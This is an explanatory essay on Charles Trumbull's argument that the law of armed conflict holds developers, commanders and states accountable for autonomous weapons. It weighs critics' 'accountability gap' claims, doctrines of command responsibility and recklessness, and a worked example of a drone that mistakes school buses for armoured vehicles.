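# Charles Trumbull on the accountability gap and state responsibility for autonomous weapons

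## Why do critics say autonomous weapons leave no one accountable?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2012, human rights groups and a UN expert have argued that such weapons would open an accountability gap, because one could kill civilians unlawfully without any person or body being held legally responsible. Charles Trumbull, an American international lawyer, disagrees. He holds that the rules of war already bind the people who develop and deploy these weapons.

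Trumbull spent most of the years from 2008 to 2024 as a lawyer at the US State Department. He advised the embassy in Baghdad, worked on the law of war in Washington, and from 2013 to 2016 was deputy (for a time acting) envoy for closing the Guantánamo prison. He joined the US mission to the UN in Geneva as deputy legal adviser in 2020 and was its legal adviser in 2022 and 2023. He was also deputy head of the US delegation to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty body in which states have debated autonomous weapons. In 2024 he moved to the University of South Carolina to teach law. He made his argument on accountability during his government years, in *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), published in the Emory International Law Review. He wrote it in a personal capacity, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*.

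### The legal terms

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military gain.

An attack can break these rules without anyone having committed a crime. A war crime is a serious violation for which a court can punish an individual. It requires both an act and a mental element, which, depending on the crime, may be intent, knowledge or, in some legal systems, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a prohibited result). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) explains that, for the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that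 the accused intended civilians to be its object. A soldier who shoots a civilian by honest mistake has not committed that crime.

State responsibility is separate from individual criminal liability. A state owes reparation for breaches of international law that are attributable to it, but state responsibility does not send anyone to prison.

The critics' case turns largely on command responsibility, a doctrine that makes a superior criminally liable for doing nothing about the crimes of subordinates. A fact sheet by the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes the classic text, Article 86(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the doctrine many times, most famously in its 2016 judgment on the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, which the Case Matrix Network excerpts. A prosecutor has to establish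 four things:

- a subordinate committed a crime for which that subordinate is criminally responsible;
- the superior had effective control over the subordinate;
- the superior knew, or had reason to know, of the crime or that it was coming;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The wording of the knowledge element varies. In Public.Law's edition of the *Rome Statute*, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, Article 28 covers a military commander who "should have known". The Yugoslavia tribunal set a stricter test, requiring that some alarming information had already reached the commander.

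### The case from Human Rights Watch

The argument reached a wide audience in November 2012 with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which Bonnie Docherty wrote with students at Harvard Law School. The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", a term Human Rights Watch also applies to weapons with a human supervisor who has no real chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch believed that no army had such weapons at the time. Trumbull recounts that the Geneva talks followed the report's release.

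In the 2012 chapter on accountability, Docherty considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot, and found it unfair or useless to punish any of them. But Human Rights Watch conceded that command responsibility "would likely apply" to a commander who knew in advance that the weapon might act unlawfully against civilians and recklessly deployed it anyway. For commanders, the gap is therefore limited to those who had no warning, or who saw the danger only when the weapon was already in the field and it was too late to reprogram it.

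Three years later, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made the same argument more harshly and with a full legal analysis. It first argues that a robot could physically carry out a war crime, such as firing on a soldier who is surrendering, but could not have the intent that makes the act a crime. International courts generally try only human beings, and even if states changed that rule, punishing a machine would be pointless because it could neither suffer nor learn from the sentence. Hardly anyone disputes that a machine cannot be held criminally responsible. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier can be tried whatever the commander knew. An autonomous weapon leaves no such direct perpetrator to try, so the search for someone accountable has to start with the people behind the weapon.

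The operator who deployed the weapon might also be held responsible. Direct responsibility applies to people who commit, plan or order a crime, but this operator did not order the particular attack. A court could only consider whether deploying the weapon in those circumstances amounted to an intention to commit the crime. An operator who deploys the weapon to kill civilians is guilty, but one who did not foresee the attack is not. Human Rights Watch thought this analysis held whether the weapon was seen as a soldier under command or as a tool, and applied it to programmers and manufacturers too. It added that responsibility would be hard to prove because the operator and programmers could blame each other for the instruction that led to the killing.

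In 2012, Human Rights Watch thought the law could reach a reckless commander. Such commanders hardly figure in its 2015 report, where direct responsibility requires an intention to commit a crime. Yet many realistic cases fall between intentional crimes and harm that nobody expected. McDougall accepts that a gap exists in some scenarios, but sees a good chance of convicting an operator of wilful killing or murder if the operator deploys a weapon in a crowded district knowing that it cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians. The same goes for an official who keeps a weapon in service after an error in its programming has come to light. The hard case is the much narrower one in which a weapon passes its legal review and tests and nobody misuses it, but it still kills civilians unlawfully in a way nobody predicted.

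### The four obstacles to command responsibility

Human Rights Watch found an obstacle in every element of command responsibility. The most drastic is that a robot cannot form intent, so it commits no crime for a commander to prevent or punish. If that is right, the doctrine never applies to autonomous weapons.

A commander would know of a coming attack only if the weapon reported its target before firing. If a human reviewed and could veto every strike, the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous. The remaining question is when a commander would have reason to know. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked for information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", which could include past offences by the same subordinates. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful attack would put the commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make and programming.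 It also asked whether mistaking a civilian for a fighter would put the commander on notice of bad proportionality judgments too. It left these questions open, and the answers could well weaken its argument, since identical software is arguably a better reason to expect a repeat than anything two soldiers in a platoon have in common.

Punishing a machine is pointless, so only the commander's duty to prevent remains. That duty is hard to carry out because a main attraction of autonomy is that the weapon reacts faster than a human can, which leaves little time to interrupt it, and the communications link may fail. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch granted that a commander can always prevent the attack by not deploying the weapon, but answered that holding back when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the advantages of having the technology. That reply is about military usefulness, which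 is an odd concern for an organisation that wants the technology banned, and it does not show that the commander lacked the power to prevent the attack.

The remaining element, effective control, fails for much the same reasons. The tribunals define it as the material ability to prevent or punish, and fast processing, malfunctions or a lost signal could remove that ability. Human Rights Watch concluded that there would be an "accountability-free period", in which a robot could attack unlawfully several times before any human had a legal duty to step in.

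The critics' argument depends on treating the machine as a subordinate soldier. If an autonomous weapon is simply a weapon, the commander who launches it is the attacker, so command responsibility is not the natural doctrine to apply, and the question is what the commander knew and intended. Human Rights Watch considered the comparison with an ordinary weapon but quickly dismissed it, reasoning that the operator would probably not have foreseen civilian casualties. That is an assumption about the facts, and how often it holds will depend on the weapon, how thoroughly its makers tested it and where it is used. Trumbull holds that the law places its duties on human beings, who cannot delegate them to machines.

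### Why the critics expect civil suits to fail

Civil claims are easier to establish, since negligence can be enough. Human Rights Watch focused on the United States, reasoning that victims who fail in a system so favorable to claimants are unlikely to do better elsewhere. Some of the obstacles are practical. Victims may be far away, they would need expensive technical experts, and the government could refuse access to the technology on the grounds that it is a state secret.

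The legal hurdles are higher. The US government has partly waived its immunity from suit, but it keeps it for discretionary policy decisions, combat activities in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. A strike abroad could fall under all three exceptions. Human Rights Watch cites Iran Air Flight 655, which the warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The families' suit against the United States failed because of the combat exception, and so did a suit against the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon.

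Manufacturers have a further defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not conceal a danger it knew of. Even without these immunities, a claimant would have to prove a defect. A court can infer one when a car's brakes fail, but an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian may have worked exactly as its designers intended, because the law of armed conflict tolerates some incidental civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch also considered compensation without proof of fault, but did not accept it as a form of accountability.

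These barriers are serious, but most of them do not come from autonomy. The immunities also protect the US military and its contractors from lawsuits over bombs and piloted aircraft, and the Vincennes had a human crew. Autonomy adds only to the difficulty of proving a software defect, which is harder with the new technology but not unique to it.

### Heyns's responsibility vacuum

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the argument to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, between the two Human Rights Watch reports. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account of the session by the campaign group Article 36, this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

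Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, argued that robots have no moral agency, so responsibility must lie with someone else. The candidates include programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders, but each raises doubts. Commanders may not understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability, and probably no single person in the manufacturing chain understands how all the components interact. If every candidate proves inappropriate or impractical, Heyns wrote, there will be a "responsibility vacuum" and impunity for all use of the weapons. He concluded that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, its use should count as unethical and unlawful.

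Heyns's argument is conditional, and he did not claim to have shown that the condition holds. He also listed ways to avoid the vacuum. States could assign responsibility before each use. They could fit the weapons with recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, since the technology may allow them to reconstruct events more closely than is usual with soldiers. They could split responsibility among several candidates, or amend the rules on command responsibility. He also suggested placing more emphasis on the responsibility of states rather than individuals, except where non-state groups use the weapons.

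That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the talk of impunity. Heyns's list of candidates does not include states. If a state must answer for what its weapons do, there can still be accountability for their use even when no individual on the list can be held responsible. Heyns's remedy was also more cautious than that of Human Rights Watch. He asked for national moratoria and an expert panel, while Human Rights Watch wanted a ban. He also raised a separate moral objection, which better liability rules would not meet. Delegating the decision to kill, he argued, could leave a vacuum of moral responsibility, because no human being would deliberate over each death and bear the burden of it.

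### No conviction, or no one answerable?

Critics make a fair case that no court could convict an individual for certain deaths, at least where a properly tested weapon does something nobody foresaw. They offer much less support for the broader claim that no person or state would be answerable for those deaths, and Human Rights Watch did not really make it. In a passing clause of the 2015 report, it accepted that state responsibility could attach "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, but it set the point aside because its subject was personal accountability. It later discussed the state only as a defendant in domestic civil suits, where immunity usually protects it. McDougall saw no convincing argument that autonomous weapons raise any special difficulty for state responsibility, which does not depend on proof of intent.

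Human Rights Watch gave several reasons for holding individuals criminally responsible. It argued that people who expect punishment are less likely to offend, and that a conviction shows victims that someone wronged them. It also argued that naming the offender spares a whole people from collective blame, which can lead to revenge. It quoted the Nuremberg tribunal of 1946: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Finally, it noted that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches. McDougall calls this last argument circular, which seems right, because the duty to prosecute applies only once someone has committed a war crime, and whether anyone has is the point in dispute.

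## Whom does Trumbull hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does?

Trumbull holds responsible the people who develop an autonomous weapon and the people who deploy it. Human Rights Watch had looked for a human who could answer for a robot soldier's crime and found nobody suitable. Trumbull does not need the robot soldier, because on his account a machine has no legal duties to breach. His argument has four steps:

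1. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines.
2. Those duties apply to decisions. A commander complies by judging reasonably and in good faith on the information available at the time, even if the attack then goes wrong.
3. When a weapon makes a targeting choice that a soldier used to make, the law still applies to the human who deployed the weapon.
4. Responsibility therefore moves from the soldier who fires a gun to the people who develop and deploy the weapon. It does not disappear.

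The first step is widely accepted. The states in the Geneva talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the same talks, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the fact that the draft text still included that principle. The United States has long held a similar view, telling the UN that what matters in law is how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

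Trumbull and the critics agree that a machine cannot be held responsible, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The critics conclude that there may be nobody to hold accountable. Trumbull reasons that some human decided to use the weapon, and that this decision was either lawful or unlawful. The shared principle does not settle the matter, because it doesn't show that any particular human broke the law. That depends on the standard for judging human decisions.

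### Reasonable decisions and bad results

Trumbull set out that standard most plainly in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a post for Articles of War, a forum hosted by the US military academy at West Point. He wrote that combatants must make reasonable, good-faith assessments using the information they have or reasonably should have. The law does not impose strict liability (liability regardless of fault), and combatants' decisions are not judged in hindsight. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull also holds that several different responses to the same situation can all be lawful.

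A civilian's death therefore does not prove that anyone broke the law, even in the critics' hardest case, where a well-tested weapon kills civilians unexpectedly. If every decision behind the attack was reasonable, Trumbull's standard implies that there may have been no violation.

Critics could fairly reply that this removes the gap only by definition, but armies already work under the same rule when a shell lands on a house that the gunners had good reason to think was empty. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further, arguing that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that differs from the legal rule of distinction. That rule governs where combatants aim and does not guarantee that every attack hits a military target.

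Trumbull thinks an attack can be lawful without being morally acceptable. In his 2023 article *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, he called the proportionality rule morally flawed because it permits foreseeable harm to innocent civilians.

### Why developers fit less easily than commanders

A soldier at a checkpoint sees a vehicle, takes it for an enemy one and fires. With an autonomous weapon, people make the equivalent judgments earlier, when they choose the training data, plan the tests and decide where and when to launch it. Existing law fits the commander's part in these judgments well, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires precautions in attack, applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does both.

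The Regulatory Review reports Trumbull's view that a violation will be plain if commanders and programmers deliberately direct a reliable weapon against civilians. His position is much less definite for a careless engineer, such as one who set the recognition software's threshold three years earlier and planned no attack. The Articles of War post urges designers to understand the legal problems and build in suitable controls, but the targeting duties it describes belong to combatants. So responsibility may shift to developers in practice without every developer acquiring a personal legal duty.

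### Unpredictable behaviour

Trumbull concedes that autonomous weapons can act unpredictably after launch, which weakens the link between the decision to deploy and the harm. Some learn from their surroundings, so they may behave differently in the field than in tests. *Warfare* (2026) explains that this troubles people because it can seem unfair to blame the operator for something the weapon did unexpectedly, even though the operator chose to use it and is a better candidate for blame than the weapon.

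The delay between launch and strike adds to the problem because, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the weapon specifically did. The same work questions whether knowing the weapon's documented capabilities is enough to trigger command responsibility. That objection is weaker against Trumbull, who can ask whether the launch was reasonable given what the commander knew about the weapon, including how badly it might go wrong.

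The delay also matters because circumstances change. A tank is a military target by its nature, but a bridge is one only while it contributes to the enemy's military action. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. Civilians are unlikely to be nearby if it finds a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, but many civilians could die if it finds the same tank driving through a town, and an operator who is not watching may not know they are there.

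To decide whether a commander acted reasonably, investigators would normally compare the commander's choice with what other commanders would have done in the same conditions, but armies have little experience with these weapons. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull proposes that states develop professional norms and national rules of engagement to fill this gap. This is sensible, though it lets the armies that use the weapons write much of the standard by which others will judge them.

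Critics would rather deal with unpredictability in advance. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft text in Geneva no longer called on states to ensure that effects are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Trumbull maintains that some unpredictability does not make a weapon unlawful. But his standard must have a limit, because launching a weapon near civilians can hardly be reasonable if the commander has no sound basis for estimating what it will do. Much of the dispute is about whether to set limits beforehand for a whole class of weapons or to judge each use afterwards.

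### The distributed knowledge problem

While a rifleman relies largely on what he can see, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon depends on programmers, testers, intelligence units, friendly forces, satellite images, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Trumbull calls this the distributed knowledge problem. According to The Regulatory Review, he admits that it will make holding individuals accountable harder. He suggests that more emphasis on state responsibility could help.

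Critics describe much the same situation. Heyns had already doubted that commanders or manufacturers understand the whole weapon. GIGA, a German research institute, adds that programmers cannot foresee how a learning system will develop and that manufacturers may be far removed from operations.

How serious this is depends on when the information existed. Test results, the locations of schools and the weather forecast are available before launch, and an army can pass them to the commander. The words "reasonably should have" mean that a commander who ignored an available test report cannot plead ignorance of it. The US delegation recommended risk assessments in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, partly because they help commanders and operators learn a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. Better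 procedures can solve much of this part of the problem.

They cannot do the same for an image that the weapon's camera captures a second before impact, when no human is watching. Another American statement from the same month, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), raised the question of when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military target. Trumbull's standard seems to imply that reliance is reasonable if testing has given the commander good grounds for it, in which case the commander's defence depends on how well the testers did their work.

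### A weapon that mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles

In the Articles of War post, Trumbull imagines a drone that loiters over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. Tests show that the drone recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles, but also that it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle and would attack it.

How many strikes hit buses depends on the traffic as well as on those rates. Trumbull gives no traffic figures, so the mix used here is only illustrative. Suppose a weapon is equally likely to come across any of 10 armoured vehicles and 40 school buses, never attacks anything else, and keeps flying until it strikes. The armoured vehicles contribute 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 expected identifications, and the buses contribute 40 × 0.10 = 4. The share of strikes that hit a bus is then 4 ÷ (9.9 + 4), or about 29 percent.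 Over 100 such missions with one drone each, an army could expect to hit about 71 armoured vehicles and 29 school buses.

Trumbull considers the risk to a bus full of children unacceptable, at least at first sight, given the modest value of destroying one armoured vehicle. He proposes three precautions. The operator can launch at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses. The operator can locate the schools, where buses generally park overnight, and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet away. In a town, the operator can choose a smaller munition to protect people near a correctly identified target.

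Suppose that the exclusion zones cover 36 of the 40 buses. The expected results are then as follows:

| Deployment | Armoured vehicles hit per 100 missions | Buses hit per 100 missions | Main effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day, without precautions | 71 | 29 | Children may be aboard |
| By night | 71 | 29 | Buses are probably empty |
| By night, with exclusion zones | 96 | 4 | Far fewer buses hit |
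| By night, with zones and a smaller munition | 96 | 4 | Less danger to people near a target |

Using the drone at night doesn't improve its recognition in this calculation. It makes a mistake much less deadly, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object, and the duty to verify targets applies at night too. The exclusion zones, not the smaller munition, reduce the number of mistaken strikes.

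The calculation also assumes that the armoured vehicles are there. If they have left and the drone passes all 40 buses once, the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98 percent, provided each identification is independent. With only four buses outside the exclusion zones, the chance is still about 34 percent. Good intelligence and a short flight time may therefore matter as much as the recognition software.

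Real error rates would vary with conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability from laboratory figures without considering who is using it and where. The drone might misidentify more or fewer buses at night than it did in daytime tests. If it always misidentified one model of bus, a town that used only that model would face a far higher risk than one in ten.

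### What commanders and designers have to do

The example supports Trumbull's central claim well. The drone and its software are the same in every row of the table, yet a daytime launch over a busy town looks indefensible and a restricted launch at night might be lawful. The difference comes from human choices, so it makes sense to judge the humans who made them. Trumbull names no acceptable error rate and leaves the commander to judge whether four mistaken strikes in 100 would be tolerable.

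Commanders therefore need to know about the bus problem, find out where the schools are and set the limits accordingly. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* describes a similar duty of "appropriate care", meaning conscious, context-specific decisions informed by the system's function, the operator's training and knowledge of the target and its surroundings.

None of this is possible if the drone has no adjustable flight boundary or the operator has never learned to use it. Trumbull cites US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over force. This US policy does not bind other countries. In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), Trumbull noted that very few states conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and he favoured a treaty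 requiring reviews, testing and training. He would put limits on area and duration in a non-binding annex of good practices.

The ICRC wants to make such limits compulsory and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That rule would forbid even the most careful version of the school-bus mission if the search area contained a parked bus or a house. For now, each state decides whether to adopt such limits, because a UN arms conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

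The example also makes Trumbull's standard easier to apply because the testers thought of school buses. If they had tested the drone only on tanks, trucks and cars, a careful commander might have launched it by day without knowing of the danger. Trumbull's standard would probably excuse that commander, and the question would then be whether whoever planned the tests was responsible. That person intended no harm, so any criminal case would depend on whether leaving out school buses was reckless, which is the test Trumbull proposes where there is no clear intent.

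## Can commanders and developers be convicted for an error they did not intend?

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose is as guilty as one who uses artillery. Trumbull considers this obvious, and scholars who disagree about much else accept it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, treat that commander as the perpetrator. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also includes people who develop a weapon for that purpose. Proof need not be a great problem. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it hard to imagine that an order or program to attack civilians would leave no trace in the machine's system.

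Trumbull expects most cases to lack clear intent. In those cases, he proposes asking whether a human acted recklessly. He wants states to develop professional norms and national rules of engagement, which would show where a commander's conduct passes from reasonable to reckless.

### What professional norms can prove

A prosecutor has to prove that the accused knew of the risk and that taking it was unjustified. Norms help mainly with the second. If an army forbids daytime launches near schools because its drone confuses buses with armoured vehicles, a commander who orders such a launch has taken a risk that the profession rejects.

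Breaking the rule does not prove that the commander knew of the danger. A commander who never learned of the bus problem and overlooked the rule was negligent. But such rules can be indirect evidence of knowledge, because a commander who trained on the rule and heard the reason for it can hardly deny knowing of the danger.

States have begun to write such norms. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* supports the work of a Canadian-led group, one of three working out the details of a US-led political declaration on military AI. The declaration's phrase "appropriate care" describes what a good commander does, but a court would still need evidence that a commander was aware of the risk to call a lapse reckless.

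A criminal court also cannot fairly judge a launch by a norm that armies adopted afterwards. National rules of engagement differ, so the same launch could look reckless in one army and acceptable in another. Armies often keep these rules secret.

### Where recklessness is enough for a conviction

The Rome Statute sets the highest bar because its Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts* that, under this article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who thinks a strike on civilians is only possible does not meet that test. Citing the International Criminal Court's 2012 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, Buchan and Tsagourias say that the standard excludes recklessness. For the crime of attacking civilians,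 an earlier decision of the court required direct intent, meaning that the accused aimed at civilians.

Additional Protocol I is more favourable to Trumbull's position. Article 85 makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol applies that word to a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Crootof notes that the commentary excludes ordinary negligence. The commentary treats a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence, which deserves at least disciplinary punishment. But for indiscriminate attacks, Article 85 also requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, so recklessness about that harm is not enough.

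The Yugoslavia tribunal followed the commentary in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial chamber held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully.

| Rule | Mental element | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 30 | Intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise | No, as a general rule |
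| Additional Protocol I, Article 85, attacks on civilians | Wilfulness | Yes, on the Red Cross reading |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 85, indiscriminate attacks | Wilfulness, plus knowledge that excessive harm will follow | No, as regards the harm |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, attacks on civilians | Wilfulness | Yes, under the Galić judgment |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | Even negligence is enough, but a subordinate must have committed a crime |

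Trumbull's test therefore matches part of the existing law. A prosecution based on it could succeed in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard, but would usually fail at the International Criminal Court. Heller lists recklessness alongside intent and knowledge as a basis for guilt, but concedes in a footnote that the Rome Statute generally excludes it and that customary law accepts it only sometimes. The United States has joined neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, so a case against an American commander would probably depend on customary law and American military law.

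### The commander who launches the weapon

Trumbull's Articles of War post does not discuss prosecution, but its example of a drone that mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle is a good test case. With the illustrative traffic used earlier, a daytime launch without precautions had a 29 percent chance of ending in a strike on a bus. A commander who has read the test report and launches anyway knows the risk, and the modest value of one armoured vehicle hardly justifies it. A court that accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state could well convict. Under Article 30, the commander has a good defence, because being aware of a 29 percent risk falls well short of knowing that a bus will be hit.

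The answer is less clear for someone who plans 100 such launches. The planner can be practically certain that at least one drone will strike a bus, which looks much more like knowledge. But near-certainty over a whole campaign cannot be enough for guilt. Even if night launches and exclusion zones reduce the expected number of mistaken strikes to about four in 100 launches, the chance of at least one is still about 98 percent. An army that fires artillery for a year can be almost as sure of killing some civilians by mistake. The court would have to ask whether the planner accepted an unjustified level of harm, which is Trumbull's question, whatever the court called the mental element.

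Crootof accepts that a prosecutor could charge someone who recklessly deploys a weapon in a city when it cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets, and she counts this among the easy cases. A conviction is harder if the weapon usually works but behaves unpredictably, because it is difficult to prove that the commander foresaw a particular strike. But a commander who knows that the weapon is unpredictable knows at least that something may go wrong.

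Heller argues that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance, especially if that behavior violated the law. This is convincing for a second incident, but before the first, the operator may have only a general awareness that complex machines sometimes fail. That awareness is probably too vague to support a conviction, since it would apply to nearly every weapon in use.

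### Can an autonomous weapon be a subordinate?

In all these cases the commander is held responsible for the launch itself, whereas command responsibility concerns a subordinate's crime. Trumbull's proposal does not appear to depend on that doctrine, which is absent from both The Regulatory Review's summary of his 2020 article and his 2025 post. His test concerns the state of mind of the person who broke the law. The doctrine would also fit badly with his premise that only humans have duties under the law of armed conflict.

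Command responsibility still matters when a human subordinate commits a crime with an autonomous weapon. Heller points out that prosecutors may not need to identify that person. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. If the guilty person must have been one of a company's programmers, their managers could be liable as civilian superiors. A prosecutor would have to show that the managers knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

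The Rome Statute holds military commanders to a negligence standard, but only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An operator who was merely reckless will usually have committed no crime under Article 30, so the negligent commander cannot be convicted either.

Buchan and Tsagourias want to treat the weapon as the commander's subordinate, at least in cyber warfare. They start from a problem that Trumbull also faces, which is that a commander who releases a weapon into a complex, changing environment may have neither intent nor knowledge. They argue that soldiers also make their own decisions, and are subordinates because they work within a system that directs, monitors and corrects them. In their view, an autonomous cyber weapon works within such a system, although the commander controls it by technical means.

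On this view, whether a commander has effective control of a weapon depends on the evidence. A commander has it if they can monitor the weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort the attack. Effective control is doubtful over a weapon like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz, because it could not communicate with its operators once it was inside the plant's closed network. A weapon that pursued a goal of its own, outside the commander's framework altogether, would fall outside the doctrine.

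Command responsibility is attractive because a commander who should have seen the danger could be guilty without having intended or known of the attack. But the doctrine still requires a crime by the subordinate, the first obstacle Human Rights Watch identified. Heller places Buchan and Tsagourias in a small group of scholars who think a weapon can have a guilty mind, and reports that nearly everyone else rejects command responsibility over machines. The majority seems right, because a court that dropped the requirement of a guilty subordinate would be creating a new offence of negligently supervising equipment, even if that offence may be a sensible one.

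Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the weapon should be treated as a subordinate. They disagree with the view, which Trumbull shares with most other lawyers, that it is only a weapon, though they do not mention him in their argument.

### The engineer who worked years before the attack

Developers are harder to convict than commanders. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, argues that by the time someone dies, the causal link to the original human mistake is already obscure. Courts deal with delay by asking whether a later event broke the chain of causation and whether the developer could have foreseen the result. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, warns that these questions may be impossible to answer if nobody can reconstruct why the software acted as it did.

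A clear causal link to an attack is not enough to convict a developer. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that a programmer whose work contributed to an attack is not criminally responsible without intent, knowledge or recklessness. An engineer may know a great deal about a weapon's flaw without knowing anything about the war in which an army will use it.

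Heller gives an example in which the engineer does know enough. A weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested its object recognition was fully aware of it. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so no gap exists.

This argument skips a step, because an accomplice normally needs someone else's crime to assist, and the officer has committed none. The Rome Statute does allow a person to commit a crime through another who is not criminally responsible. That form of guilt suits someone who deceives an officer to have the policemen killed, but it is a poor fit for a programmer who wanted the software to work and hoped the flaw would never matter.

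Aiding a crime also has its own mental element, and carelessness does not satisfy it under either the Rome Statute or the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The tribunal required only knowledge that the help would assist the crime, a standard that could cover an engineer who keeps supplying software to a unit he knows is using it against civilians.

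Much therefore depends on who knew about the flaw and whether they reported it. If the programmer reported it, the commander who received the report is the obvious suspect. If the programmer hid it, the commander has a defence and the case against the programmer is much stronger. If nobody tested the weapon on police uniforms or school buses, perhaps no one knew of the risk. In that case, the person who planned the tests was at worst negligent, unless a colleague had raised the problem and been ignored.

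A test based on awareness thus gives developers a reason not to look for flaws. Trumbull's professional norms could weaken that incentive. If states agreed on a list of required tests, an engineer who deliberately skipped one would find it harder to claim ignorance of the danger. Bo mentions that the official who conducts the legal review of a new weapon could also be criminally responsible for a serious failure, but only if the duty to review binds individuals as well as states.

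DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not to the technology. This is largely fair when the gap comes from missing evidence, since an army can choose to keep test reports and software logs. Responsible Statecraft proposes requiring armies to disclose algorithms after a strike and admit independent investigators, as happens after air accidents. These measures would help show who knew what, but they could not make an engineer's honest oversight a crime.

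### When nobody was reckless

Crootof considers cases in which a weapon does something that amounts to a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, although no human acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks such cases are inevitable and that nobody can or should be held criminally liable for them. She wrote four years before Trumbull's article, so she is arguing against the general claim that criminal law can deal with such cases.

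Trumbull can accept most of this, since his test would acquit the same people. But conduct can be unreasonable without being reckless. A commander who carelessly fails to read a test report may have broken the duty to take precautions without committing a war crime. Under Trumbull's proposal, that commander would go unpunished, at least by a war crimes court.

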